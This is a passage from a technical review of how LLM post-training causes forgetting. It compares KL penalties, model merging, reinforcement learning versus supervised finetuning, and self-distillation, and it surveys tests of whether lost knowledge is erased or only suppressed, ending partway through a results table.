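The stronger penalty recovered almost three quarters of the loss in mathematics and kept most of the gain on TruthfulQA. MMLU scores barely changed in any of the models, so a developer who tracked only factual knowledge would have seen no reason to change β. However, these scores come from the retrained model and do not directly show what the blend would have retained.

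Blending requires both models to run for every token, which doubles the computation and memory. Averaging the two models' parameters avoids this. If finetuning changes a model only slightly, its logits change almost linearly with its parameters, so averaging with mixing weight α gives nearly the same predictions as blending with λ = α. On Zephyr, averaging worked but scored lower than blending on MT-Bench. Another way to save computation is to use blending only to find a promising β and then retrain once with that value.

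Lin and colleagues found that averaging retains more of the earlier model's abilities than a stronger KL penalty does. This seems to conflict with the derivation, which implies that the two should perform alike because a mixture imitates a larger β. But the formula describes only the prompts used in training, and a KL penalty protects other abilities only indirectly, whereas a mixture includes the earlier model on every prompt. This could explain why mixing protects abilities that the penalty misses, although neither study tests it.

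### Merging during training

Averaging after training can only choose among points between two finished models. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, tried merging at every training step instead. With w as the merging weight, each step in their OnDARE method is

new parameters = current parameters + (1 − w) · D(update) + w · D(θ_SFT − θ_base),

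where D randomly keeps some of the values and sets the rest to zero. The last term repeats a small part of the change that instruction tuning made to the base model. Unlike a penalty, it does not grow as the model moves away from its reference. It pushes in the same general direction at every step, so w has to be tiny. Lu and colleagues tested values from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ and got the best benchmark average at 5 × 10⁻⁷. They warn that large values make training unstable.

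Three instruction-tuned models were trained with DPO on about 61,000 response pairs and evaluated by their average performance on 12 benchmarks. The table compares OnDARE with three ways of merging the models from before and after DPO. TIES keeps the largest parameter changes and resolves conflicts in their direction, while DARE drops changes at random.

| Method | Qwen 1.8B: benchmarks | Qwen 1.8B: AlpacaEval | Qwen 7B: benchmarks | Qwen 7B: AlpacaEval | Llama 8B: benchmarks | Llama 8B: AlpacaEval |
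|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 41.8 | 3.99 | 57.3 | 10.71 | 57.7 | 22.92 |
| DPO | 41.8 | 4.79 | 58.4 | 11.66 | 58.0 | 24.10 |
| DPO, then simple averaging | 42.0 | 3.83 | 58.2 | 10.01 | 56.8 | 24.12 |
| DPO, then TIES | 41.7 | 4.38 | 59.0 | 10.31 | 58.0 | 24.31 |
| DPO, then DARE | 42.0 | 4.07 | 58.6 | 10.07 | 58.5 | 24.28 |
| OnDARE | 42.3 | 4.84 | 59.5 | 11.94 | 59.3 | 25.67 |

OnDARE improved both measures on all three models, but little of the gain was in factual knowledge. MMLU scores changed by −0.2 to +0.8 points relative to ordinary DPO. On the Llama model, most of the 1.3-point gain in the average came from a 6.6-point improvement on a test of unwanted switching between languages, and the programming score fell by 1.3 points. OnDARE also failed to help retention with IPO, a variant of DPO, where it lowered the benchmark average from 58.1 to 57.0.

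Merging less often, at intervals of 5 to 200 steps, reduced MT-Bench scores more than it reduced benchmark averages, so frequent merging seems to matter more for learning preferences than for preventing forgetting. Merging also worked alongside the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, a TIES version of the method performed about as well as ordinary training on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. At β = 0.001, ordinary training lowered the MT-Bench score from the starting model's 6.97 to 6.25, while the merged version stayed above 6.9 and retained more on the benchmarks. Merging needs extra memory during training to store the weight changes from instruction tuning.

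Other methods average finetuned models without mixing in the base model. *SALSA* (2024) trains two instruction-tuned models on the same data with different random seeds and uses their average, a "model soup", as the reference model in RLHF. Equal weights worked best. *Rewarded soups* (2023) averages models trained on different rewards, which lets developers choose the balance between rewards after training. Because they leave out the base model, these methods address the quality of the reference model and the choice of reward more than the loss of pretraining knowledge.

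### Why the results for averaging differ

Lu and colleagues' results are much less favourable to averaging after training than Lin and colleagues'. Only DARE raised the benchmark average on all three models, and by no more than 0.5 points. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, all three merging methods gave lower AlpacaEval scores than the model had before DPO, although differences this small could be due to chance. Harmon and colleagues, whose comparison of released models is described later, also found that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting.

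The results disagree partly because some experiments had more lost performance to recover than others. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, translation collapsed during RLHF, so returning part of the way to the earlier model brought a large benefit. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, DPO left the benchmark average unchanged or slightly higher.

The separate scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen fit this explanation. All three merging methods improved its programming score and reduced unwanted language switching, both of which DPO had made worse. They also lowered its scores in mathematics, reading comprehension and instruction-following, which DPO had raised. These gains and losses largely cancel in the average. The smaller Qwen model is an exception in reading comprehension, where merging did little to restore its loss.

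The result also depends on which earlier model is mixed in. Lin et al. and Lu et al. used an instruction-tuned model. Hu et al. used a base model, which can restore more of the original calibration but also brings back the tendency to continue a prompt instead of obeying it.

Hu and colleagues identified the best α from the same benchmark scores they report. Picking the highest of nine mixtures makes the gain look larger than it would be on new questions. This hardly matters for the large Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, where the curve is smooth and the gain over the finetuned model exceeds 4 points on about 12,000 questions. It matters more for GPQA, where the gains are only a point or two and the test is much smaller.

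## Experiments that compare supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning

Penalties, replay and model averaging are deliberate ways to limit forgetting. Reinforcement learning may limit it even without these methods, because the model learns from responses it was already fairly likely to give. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained the same models on the same tasks with reinforcement learning and with supervised finetuning (SFT), and most found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. They disagree about the reason, which affects how much regularisation through β is still needed to limit forgetting.

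### Forgetting without a penalty

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on three separate tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions and choosing the right software call for a user's request. For mathematics and chemistry, SFT used worked answers from stronger models, filtered to those with a correct final answer. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, which generates a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and the KL weight was zero.

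A low learning rate reduces both learning and forgetting, so comparing a single pair of runs could mislead. The researchers instead trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the tradeoff frontiers. They measured retention as the average of six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval. As accuracy on the new task rose, this average hardly changed along the reinforcement learning frontier but fell along the SFT frontier. With SFT, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp loss of retention, while on the other two tasks the loss became steep only near the model's highest accuracy. SFT runs on chemistry with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern from a higher starting point.

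The researchers tested whether finetuning had changed only the form of the answers. They compared the model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after finetuning, on a scale where 1 means that each paragraph keeps the same neighbours. At similar accuracy on the new task, the model scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. SFT had therefore changed more than the form of the answers, although this does not show that the model had lost any facts.

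### The ParityMNIST experiment

Training language models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a small image classifier. It labels handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and any label with the same parity as the true digit counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. As in most language tasks, very different distributions of answers can be equally accurate.

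The experiment had four steps:

1. Pretrain a three-layer network on 500 digit images and 500 images of clothing. Each digit gets a random label of the correct parity, and an extra input tells the network which task it is doing.
2. Finetune the network on digits alone. In reinforcement learning, any label of the correct parity earns the reward. In one version of SFT, every even digit has the label 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, even digits have the label 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5.
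3. Test the network on clothing to measure forgetting.
4. Repeat with 15 learning rates and other settings, which gave about 500 results per method, including checkpoints from partway through training.

SFT again caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy, and its two versions had different accuracy-forgetting frontiers. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the original and finetuned networks, measured on digit images, the results for all the methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

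They then constructed labels that would make the network always correct while keeping it as close as possible to the original. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.15, and the odd labels a total of 0.20. The closest distribution that is always correct drops the odd labels and divides the other probabilities by 0.80. Its KL divergence from the original, averaged over the new distribution, is ln(1/0.80), or 0.22. A network that always answers 0 is just as accurate, but its KL divergence is ln(1/0.10), or 2.3.

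SFT on these constructed labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's tradeoff. This is the best evidence that forgetting depends on which distribution the network learns, because the SFT runs differed only in their labels.

Forward KL predicted forgetting best, and reverse KL came close with an R² of 0.93. Changes in the parameters had an R² of at most 0.58, even when weighted by Fisher information as in EWC, and changes in internal activations reached 0.55.

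In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They may be right, but they did not repeat the test with constructed labels on a language model, so the evidence that a smaller KL causes less forgetting comes mainly from a three-layer network. They also say they do not know why a large shift on a new task damages old abilities.

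### Why on-policy training stays close

Suppose we sample many responses to a prompt from a model and keep only the correct ones. The relative frequencies of the correct responses stay the same. Their distribution is the rescaled one from the digit example, which is the closest to the model's own distribution among those that produce only correct responses. Each step of reinforcement learning moves the model towards this distribution, while SFT moves it towards the demonstrations, even if they are very improbable under the model.

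*RL's Razor* includes a proof that, with a reward of 0 or 1, repeated steps of this kind lead to the closest always-correct model that the training can represent. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of models that neural networks generally don't belong to, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result.

The formula for π* leads to the same conclusion. With a reward of 0 or 1, it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, e^(1/β), before rescaling. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong response also approaches zero, and the correct responses keep their relative probabilities. On-policy training without a penalty thus acts like training with a very small β. It favours the solution closest to the starting model among those with equal reward, but does not sacrifice reward to stay closer.

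How far the model has to move depends on how often it already succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, the closest distribution that is always correct has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the model's current one, which is 0.9 for a success rate of 40% and 4.6 for 1%.

### Old and new modes

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, made a similar comparison with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a total. The SFT models trained on correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows the gain on the target task and the average drop on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

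| Model and target | SFT: gain | SFT: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO caused far less forgetting than SFT in every row. But on IFEval, SFT raised the score about 7 points more than GRPO did, so part of the difference in forgetting there may come from SFT's larger gain.

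The result seems odd given which direction of KL each method minimises. SFT minimises forward KL, which encourages a model to cover everything the target contains. KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which is *mode-seeking*, meaning the model can concentrate on one peak, or mode, of the target and leave out the rest. One might therefore expect reinforcement learning to make a model lose old abilities.

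Chen and colleagues explain the result with a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. A model that is a single bell curve has to leave the old peak to reach the new one. In this case reverse KL caused more forgetting, reducing overlap with the old peak by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for forward KL. Because a language model already has many kinds of behaviour, they also tried a model with two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a smaller one some way from the new task. Reverse KL moved the smaller peak to the new task and left the other almost unchanged. Forward KL, trained only on examples of the new task, took probability away from the old peak and reduced the overlap by 0.12. When the new task was further from the model's starting peaks, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting.

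*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports part of this account by proving that, in a similar model, the reverse-KL optimum keeps the correct share of probability on the old peak. But the proof's target includes the old peak, whereas a reward for chemistry answers does not cover translation.

### Where KL fails as a predictor

Chen and colleagues also tested whether KL predicts forgetting and found a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. The table gives the results for the two smaller models. Self-SFT means finetuning on correct responses that the model generated before training began.

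| Model and target | Self-SFT: KL | Self-SFT: drop | SFT: KL | SFT: drop | GRPO: KL | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
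| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in every row. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL had the smaller drop in four of the six rows. KL also predicts forgetting poorly across tasks. The Llama model had a larger KL after GRPO training on Countdown than in any of its IFEval or MMLU runs, yet its performance did not drop.

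A correlation of 0.52 corresponds to a linear R² of about 0.27, which is not directly comparable with the 0.71 in *RL's Razor* because that figure comes from a quadratic fit. Chen and colleagues also combined tasks whose KL values differ by a factor of thousands, and estimated each value from only 100 examples. Even so, the results suggest that KL is more useful for tracking one task during training than for comparing datasets or tasks.

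### Negative examples and selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven image-and-text tasks in turn. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT and rose to 48.3% with GRPO. SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy to 33.2%, so training on the tasks in sequence was not the main cause of the drop. GRPO learned less than SFT on some tasks. On questions about medical images, it raised accuracy from 21.8% to 41.3%, while SFT raised it to 62.2%.

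They explain this by which prompts change the model. GRPO gives each response an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average for the group of responses to the same prompt, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. If all the responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt causes no update. SFT pushes the model towards the demonstration on every prompt, even when the model has already learned the task or the question is far too hard for it.

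*RL's Razor* describes this explanation as learning from negative examples, since GRPO makes wrong responses less probable and SFT never sees any. To test it, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | With negative examples | Without negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | GRPO | REINFORCE with a weight of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones |
| Fixed data | SimPO, which trains on pairs of correct and wrong responses | SFT |

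Both on-policy methods retained more than SFT and had a lower KL divergence from the starting model, while SimPO behaved much like SFT. Chen and colleagues also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which does not use GRPO's advantage formula. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less but still forgot little. Their largest drop from forgetting was 7.7 points, for Llama 8B trained on IFEval, compared with 27.8 for SFT.

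These tests rule out negative examples as the main cause, but they only partly answer Lai and colleagues. REINFORCE updates the model when every response is right, so skipping those prompts cannot be essential. But it makes no update when every response is wrong, so it never forces the model towards an answer it could not have produced. Self-SFT is a better test of whether skipping prompts the model cannot solve explains the result, because it skips them too, yet it caused drops of up to 34.6 points. Generating responses throughout training therefore seems to matter in its own right.

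### Getting the same retention from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many developers have only examples of good responses. One compromise that takes little compute is to generate new training responses at intervals. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models produce new correct responses at the start of each epoch, then finetuned the models on those responses. The models matched or beat SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting.

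Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B was finetuned on its own answers to general chat prompts. The model's score on IFEval fell at every practical learning rate. The suggested reason is that each small batch differs a little from the model's average behaviour, so the first updates shift the model and the remaining responses no longer quite match what it would now write.

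*On-policy distillation*, which Li and colleagues used for finance, avoids this because the student model keeps generating new responses and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. Thinking Machines used it to repair Qwen3-8B after training the model on internal company documents.

| Training | Company knowledge (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 18 | 85 |
| Documents only | 43 | 45 |
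| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mix, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

The chat data consisted of the original model's responses, and no proportion of it fully preserved the IFEval score. Further training on chat prompts, with the original model as the teacher, restored most of the lost instruction-following ability without losing the new knowledge.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question and a demonstration, while the student's contains only the question. The teacher's answers can therefore convey what to learn from the demonstration in wording close to the model's own. On the tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right tool call 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one. The model's KL divergence from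 the original model was 0.68 with the demonstration in its prompt and 1.26 after SFT.

The next table shows the results of training on chemistry. The average covers the same six benchmarks as in *RL's Razor*.

| Training | Chemistry | MMLU | IFEval | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 32.1 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 64.6 | 35.3 | 53.4 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 66.0 | 68.7 | 52.9 | 60.2 |
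| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 70.7 | 66.8 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered the model's IFEval score by 39 points but its MMLU score by only 7, so it damaged instruction-following much more than factual knowledge. Self-distillation avoided most of both losses and also taught new facts better. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly with self-distillation and 80% with SFT.

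Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at learning from a demonstration in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to use self-distillation to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. Turning a base model into an assistant is another large change in the form of its output, so the method may suit later training better than the first round of instruction tuning.

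In a related method, SDPO, the teacher receives a correct solution or feedback on the student's attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO and reports that it balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO on a programming task. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, but after the other three stages it had fallen to 34.4%, and accuracy on tool use had dropped from 48.9% before training to 9.9%. A version of SDPO whose teacher changed faster collapsed after the third stage. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the starting model in every category.

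The reason is similar to the one for the digit network that always answered 0. The student trains on responses it generates itself, but the teacher determines which next words it learns to produce. A teacher that has seen the solution may favour one style of reasoning when many would work. Wang and colleagues prove that learning from such a teacher generally moves the student further from the original model than is necessary to reach the same success rate. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 62.9% to 58.7% after the mathematics stage, and averaging the parameters from before and after that stage in equal parts raised it to 62.3%.

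### What this means for β

On tasks with a checkable answer, on-policy training can preserve much of the knowledge that β is meant to protect. Chen and colleagues found similar gains and drops with GRPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. Lai and colleagues found that removing a penalty of 0.01 lowered average accuracy on the seven tasks only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable and needed restarts. When the models reasoned before answering, scores fell from 48.3% to 45.2% on MMLU-Pro and from 88.5% to 74.2% on a test of whether they describe objects that aren't in an image. A small penalty may therefore be worth keeping for stability even if it does little for retention.

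Raising β does not reliably reduce forgetting when it occurs. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used image-and-text tasks from 2025 that were less familiar to the models, and found that reinforcement learning forgot earlier tasks as it learned new ones. GRPO's KL penalty, which covers only the current task's prompts, did not prevent this and made the models learn less. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a reward between 0 and 1, the loss on an old task is at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence on that task's prompts. The penalty does not measure K. The bound guarantees a loss of no more than 10 points only if K is 0.02 or less.

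InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was on-policy and had a KL penalty, yet reading comprehension fell sharply without replay, so on-policy training alone may not preserve pretrained abilities. One likely reason is that its reward model gives almost every response a different score, so without a penalty the optimum is the single highest-scoring response. If that response has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model, its KL divergence from that model is about 139. With a reward of 0 or 1, many responses are equally good, and training can favour those closest to the reference model. On a checkable task that the reference model already solves 40% of the time, the divergence can be as low as 0.9. The penalty weight β therefore matters more when the reward comes from human preferences.

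Most of these experiments teach narrow skills, such as answering chemistry questions or making software calls, to models that have already had instruction tuning. IFEval is the closest to instruction-following, but it covers only instructions that a program can check. The experiments mostly treat broad conversation as an ability to retain rather than one to teach. On AlpacaEval, Llama 8B's win rate fell from 41.6% to 11.6% after SFT on MMLU questions, but was 41.2% after reinforcement learning on the same questions. None of the experiments turns a base model into a general assistant with each method and compares what the resulting models forget, so they give only indirect evidence about the first and largest step of alignment finetuning.

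## Tests of whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach

If a model's score drops after finetuning, the knowledge may be erased, so that nothing in the parameters favours the right answer, or it may be suppressed, so that the parameters still hold it but the model no longer uses it for the question. If a finetuned model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, and a few examples in the prompt bring back "Canberra", the fact was suppressed. If none of the prompts tried brings it back, the fact may be erased, or a different prompt might still recover it.

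Whether knowledge is suppressed or erased affects how strongly developers should regularise. Suppressed knowledge may return with a better prompt or brief retraining, so a low β or γ does less lasting harm, although users who don't know the better prompt still get a worse answer. If finetuning would erase the knowledge, developers need to protect it before finetuning starts. Afterwards, they can only teach the facts again or take them from a saved copy of the earlier model, for example by averaging the two models. Recovery through averaging doesn't show that the finetuned model had kept the knowledge, because it may have come from the earlier model.

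Ordinary question-answering scores cannot show whether finetuning has removed knowledge or only made it harder to reach. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) points out that these scores depend on both what a model knows and how it retrieves and produces the answer.

### Changing the prompt

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that finetuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt. After training on medical exams, for example, a model may treat a history question like a medical one, and a different prompt may bring back its old behaviour.

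Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on multiple-choice medical questions with explanations. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its accuracy on the non-medical parts of MMLU, which does supply options, rose slightly. To rule out a difference between the benchmarks, the researchers asked about the same facts with and without answer options. The free-answer score fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Multiple choice is easier, however, because a model can recognise an answer that it could not produce.

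Another test examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before finetuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 232 of them (77%), the answer was in the wrong form, often because the model added an explanation, which exact match does not allow. With four solved examples in the prompt, the model answered 270 of the 300 (90%) correctly, so at least 38 of the recovered answers had failed for another reason, such as a wrong name. Very little of this loss was erasure, and much of it was hardly suppression either, since the model often gave the right fact in too many words.

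A KL penalty can prevent some of these failures. Chen and colleagues penalised departures from the base model on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, which raised the TriviaQA score after medical finetuning from 44.0% to 51.6% with no loss of medical accuracy. Replaying the same passages as ordinary training text lowered the score to 32.9%. Marek and colleagues had also found that a KL penalty on outside text can help where training on the same text does harm. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the penalty barely changed the TriviaQA score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a larger penalty weight did not always improve the Llama model's recall.

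In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on earlier tasks by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning and, separately, by adding a meaningless suffix to the instruction. The partial reasoning may itself supply some of what the model has lost. The suffix is better evidence that the ability survived, provided it also works on questions that weren't used to choose it.

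### Brief retraining

Retraining is a stronger intervention than a new prompt, but a model that answers correctly afterwards may have learned the answer again rather than remembered it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two cases. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

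The researchers then retrained copies of the model for one epoch on questions about half of the original data and tested them on questions about the other half. Accuracy on the other half was nearly 100% for copies taken during those first 150 steps, and 96% for copies taken at the end. One fictional person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the model could not have learned these answers during retraining. It had kept nearly all the facts but lost the ability to use them to answer the questions.

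This design is hard to repeat with real facts because they are related. For example, retraining on a fact about Australian cities could help a model answer a test question about Australia's capital. The retraining was also brief only in relative terms, since one epoch covered half of a large dataset. Zheng and colleagues saw recovery without any old examples when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight real tasks in turn. Scores on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and rebounded during training on a different task. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with fictional people, because the later task may have taught some of the same skills.

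Even when the facts survive, it can be difficult to keep them usable. The table shows accuracy after training on the new people with different remedies. The weight λ multiplies the EWC penalty on parameter changes.

| Remedy | Original people (%) | New people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC, λ = 1 million | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| EWC, λ = 10 million | 9.3 | 94.4 |
| Gradient projection (attention layers) | 13.3 | 99.9 |
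| Freezing the lowest seven layers, with early stopping | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replaying 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Replaying 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

A tenfold increase in the EWC weight made both scores worse. Zheng and colleagues traced much of the early damage to the lowest layers, to which EWC did not assign especially high importance. Replay worked best, probably because it keeps training the model on the old questions. Storing two and a half times as much old data added less than 4 points, which makes sense if the examples mainly maintain how the model answers.

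### Forgetting that reverses by itself

In some cases, the knowledge returns without a change of prompt or any training on the old data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a transformer on two groups of fictional people. The first group's attributes, such as hometown and employer, came from one half of the possible answers, and the second group's came from the other half. They then finetuned the model only on new people whose attributes came from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

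Two kinds of change, suppression and erosion, explain this pattern. Suppose that for one old fact the model gives the correct answer, Boston, a score of 5. It gives Denver, from the same half of the answers, a score of 3, and Lyon, from the other half, a score of 1. Early in finetuning, every new answer lies in Lyon's half, so training raises all the scores in that half by, say, 6 points. This suppresses the old fact. Lyon now has the highest score, 7, but Boston still scores above Denver, and subtracting the 6 points would make Boston the top answer again. Training also makes small changes that differ from fact to fact. If these eventually lower Boston's score to 2, below Denver's, the fact has eroded, which is a slow form of erasure, and no correction shared by all the facts can restore it.

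Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change in scores across the old facts. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The recovery happens because the shared shift eventually makes the new people harder to tell apart, and training then reverses it. A layer in the network keeps the total size of the internal signal fixed, so a large shared shift leaves less of the signal for what is specific to each person. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, so some of the extra forgetting they cause is temporary.

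The researchers then finetuned OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on real text, on documents about either invented people or real products whose manufacturers it could not name. They tracked facts the model had previously answered correctly. Recall of these old facts collapsed in both runs. It later recovered in the run with invented people but kept declining in the run with products, perhaps because the type of product is a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful. In both runs, removing the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned these, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited one did at the same accuracy on new facts.

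Steady forgetting can therefore be mostly suppression, even if more training never reverses it. The comparison between facts about people and facts about products uses one small model, and Palit and colleagues note that the two sets differ in other ways. But a score from a single checkpoint cannot show how much of a loss is permanent.

### Looking inside the model

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's internal activations. *LUMOS* (2026) uses linear probes to measure retained knowledge. It pairs each question with a correct and an incorrect answer, records the activations at the last token, and trains a separate classifier for each layer. It chooses the best layer on development questions, then reports the average probability that this layer's classifier gives to correct answers in a test set. If this score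 stays high while the model's own answers get worse, the activations still contain information that doesn't appear in the answers.

However, a probe can find information that the model never uses, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) emphasises. Some of what probes find is also available from the model's output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time.

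The model had mostly computed the right ranking but applied a bad cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mainly because they also moved the cut-off. This is one explanation of how a short prompt can restore much of a lost score without teaching the model anything. However, the experiment tested logic, not recall of facts. Villuri and colleagues also warn that when models write free answers, ten simple features of the visible text can match or beat a probe, so a high probe score may reflect wording.

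A more direct method is to change the activations and measure how the answer changes. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied one activation at a time from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, and recorded how far this shifted the output from "false" towards "true". Repeating this for each layer and word maps where the fact affects the output.

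For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the maps before and after alignment finetuning had correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven sets of facts. Activations copied from the base model into the finetuned model also worked almost every time, but copying in the other direction often failed. Alignment finetuning therefore seems to keep the base model's representations of these facts and add new ones.

These results make widespread erasure of simple facts unlikely, but the maps average over many statements, so they could miss the loss of individual facts. Du and colleagues also set the weaker half of each map's range to zero, which hides small changes. Even so, some individual points differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Facts like which country a city is in are also among those a model is least likely to lose.

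### Finetuning on facts the model doesn't know

Instruction-tuning data often contain facts that the base model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what these do to existing knowledge in Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They first asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. This gave four categories:

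- *HighlyKnown*: the most likely answer is correct with every prompt.
- *MaybeKnown*: the most likely answer is correct with some prompts.
- *WeaklyKnown*: only sampled answers are ever correct.
- *Unknown*: no answer is correct.

They then trained separate models on each category and tested them on other questions. The table gives accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after five to ten epochs, and after 50 epochs, when the models had learned all their training examples.

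| Training examples | HighlyKnown, early | HighlyKnown, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown, early | MaybeKnown, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 | 98.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
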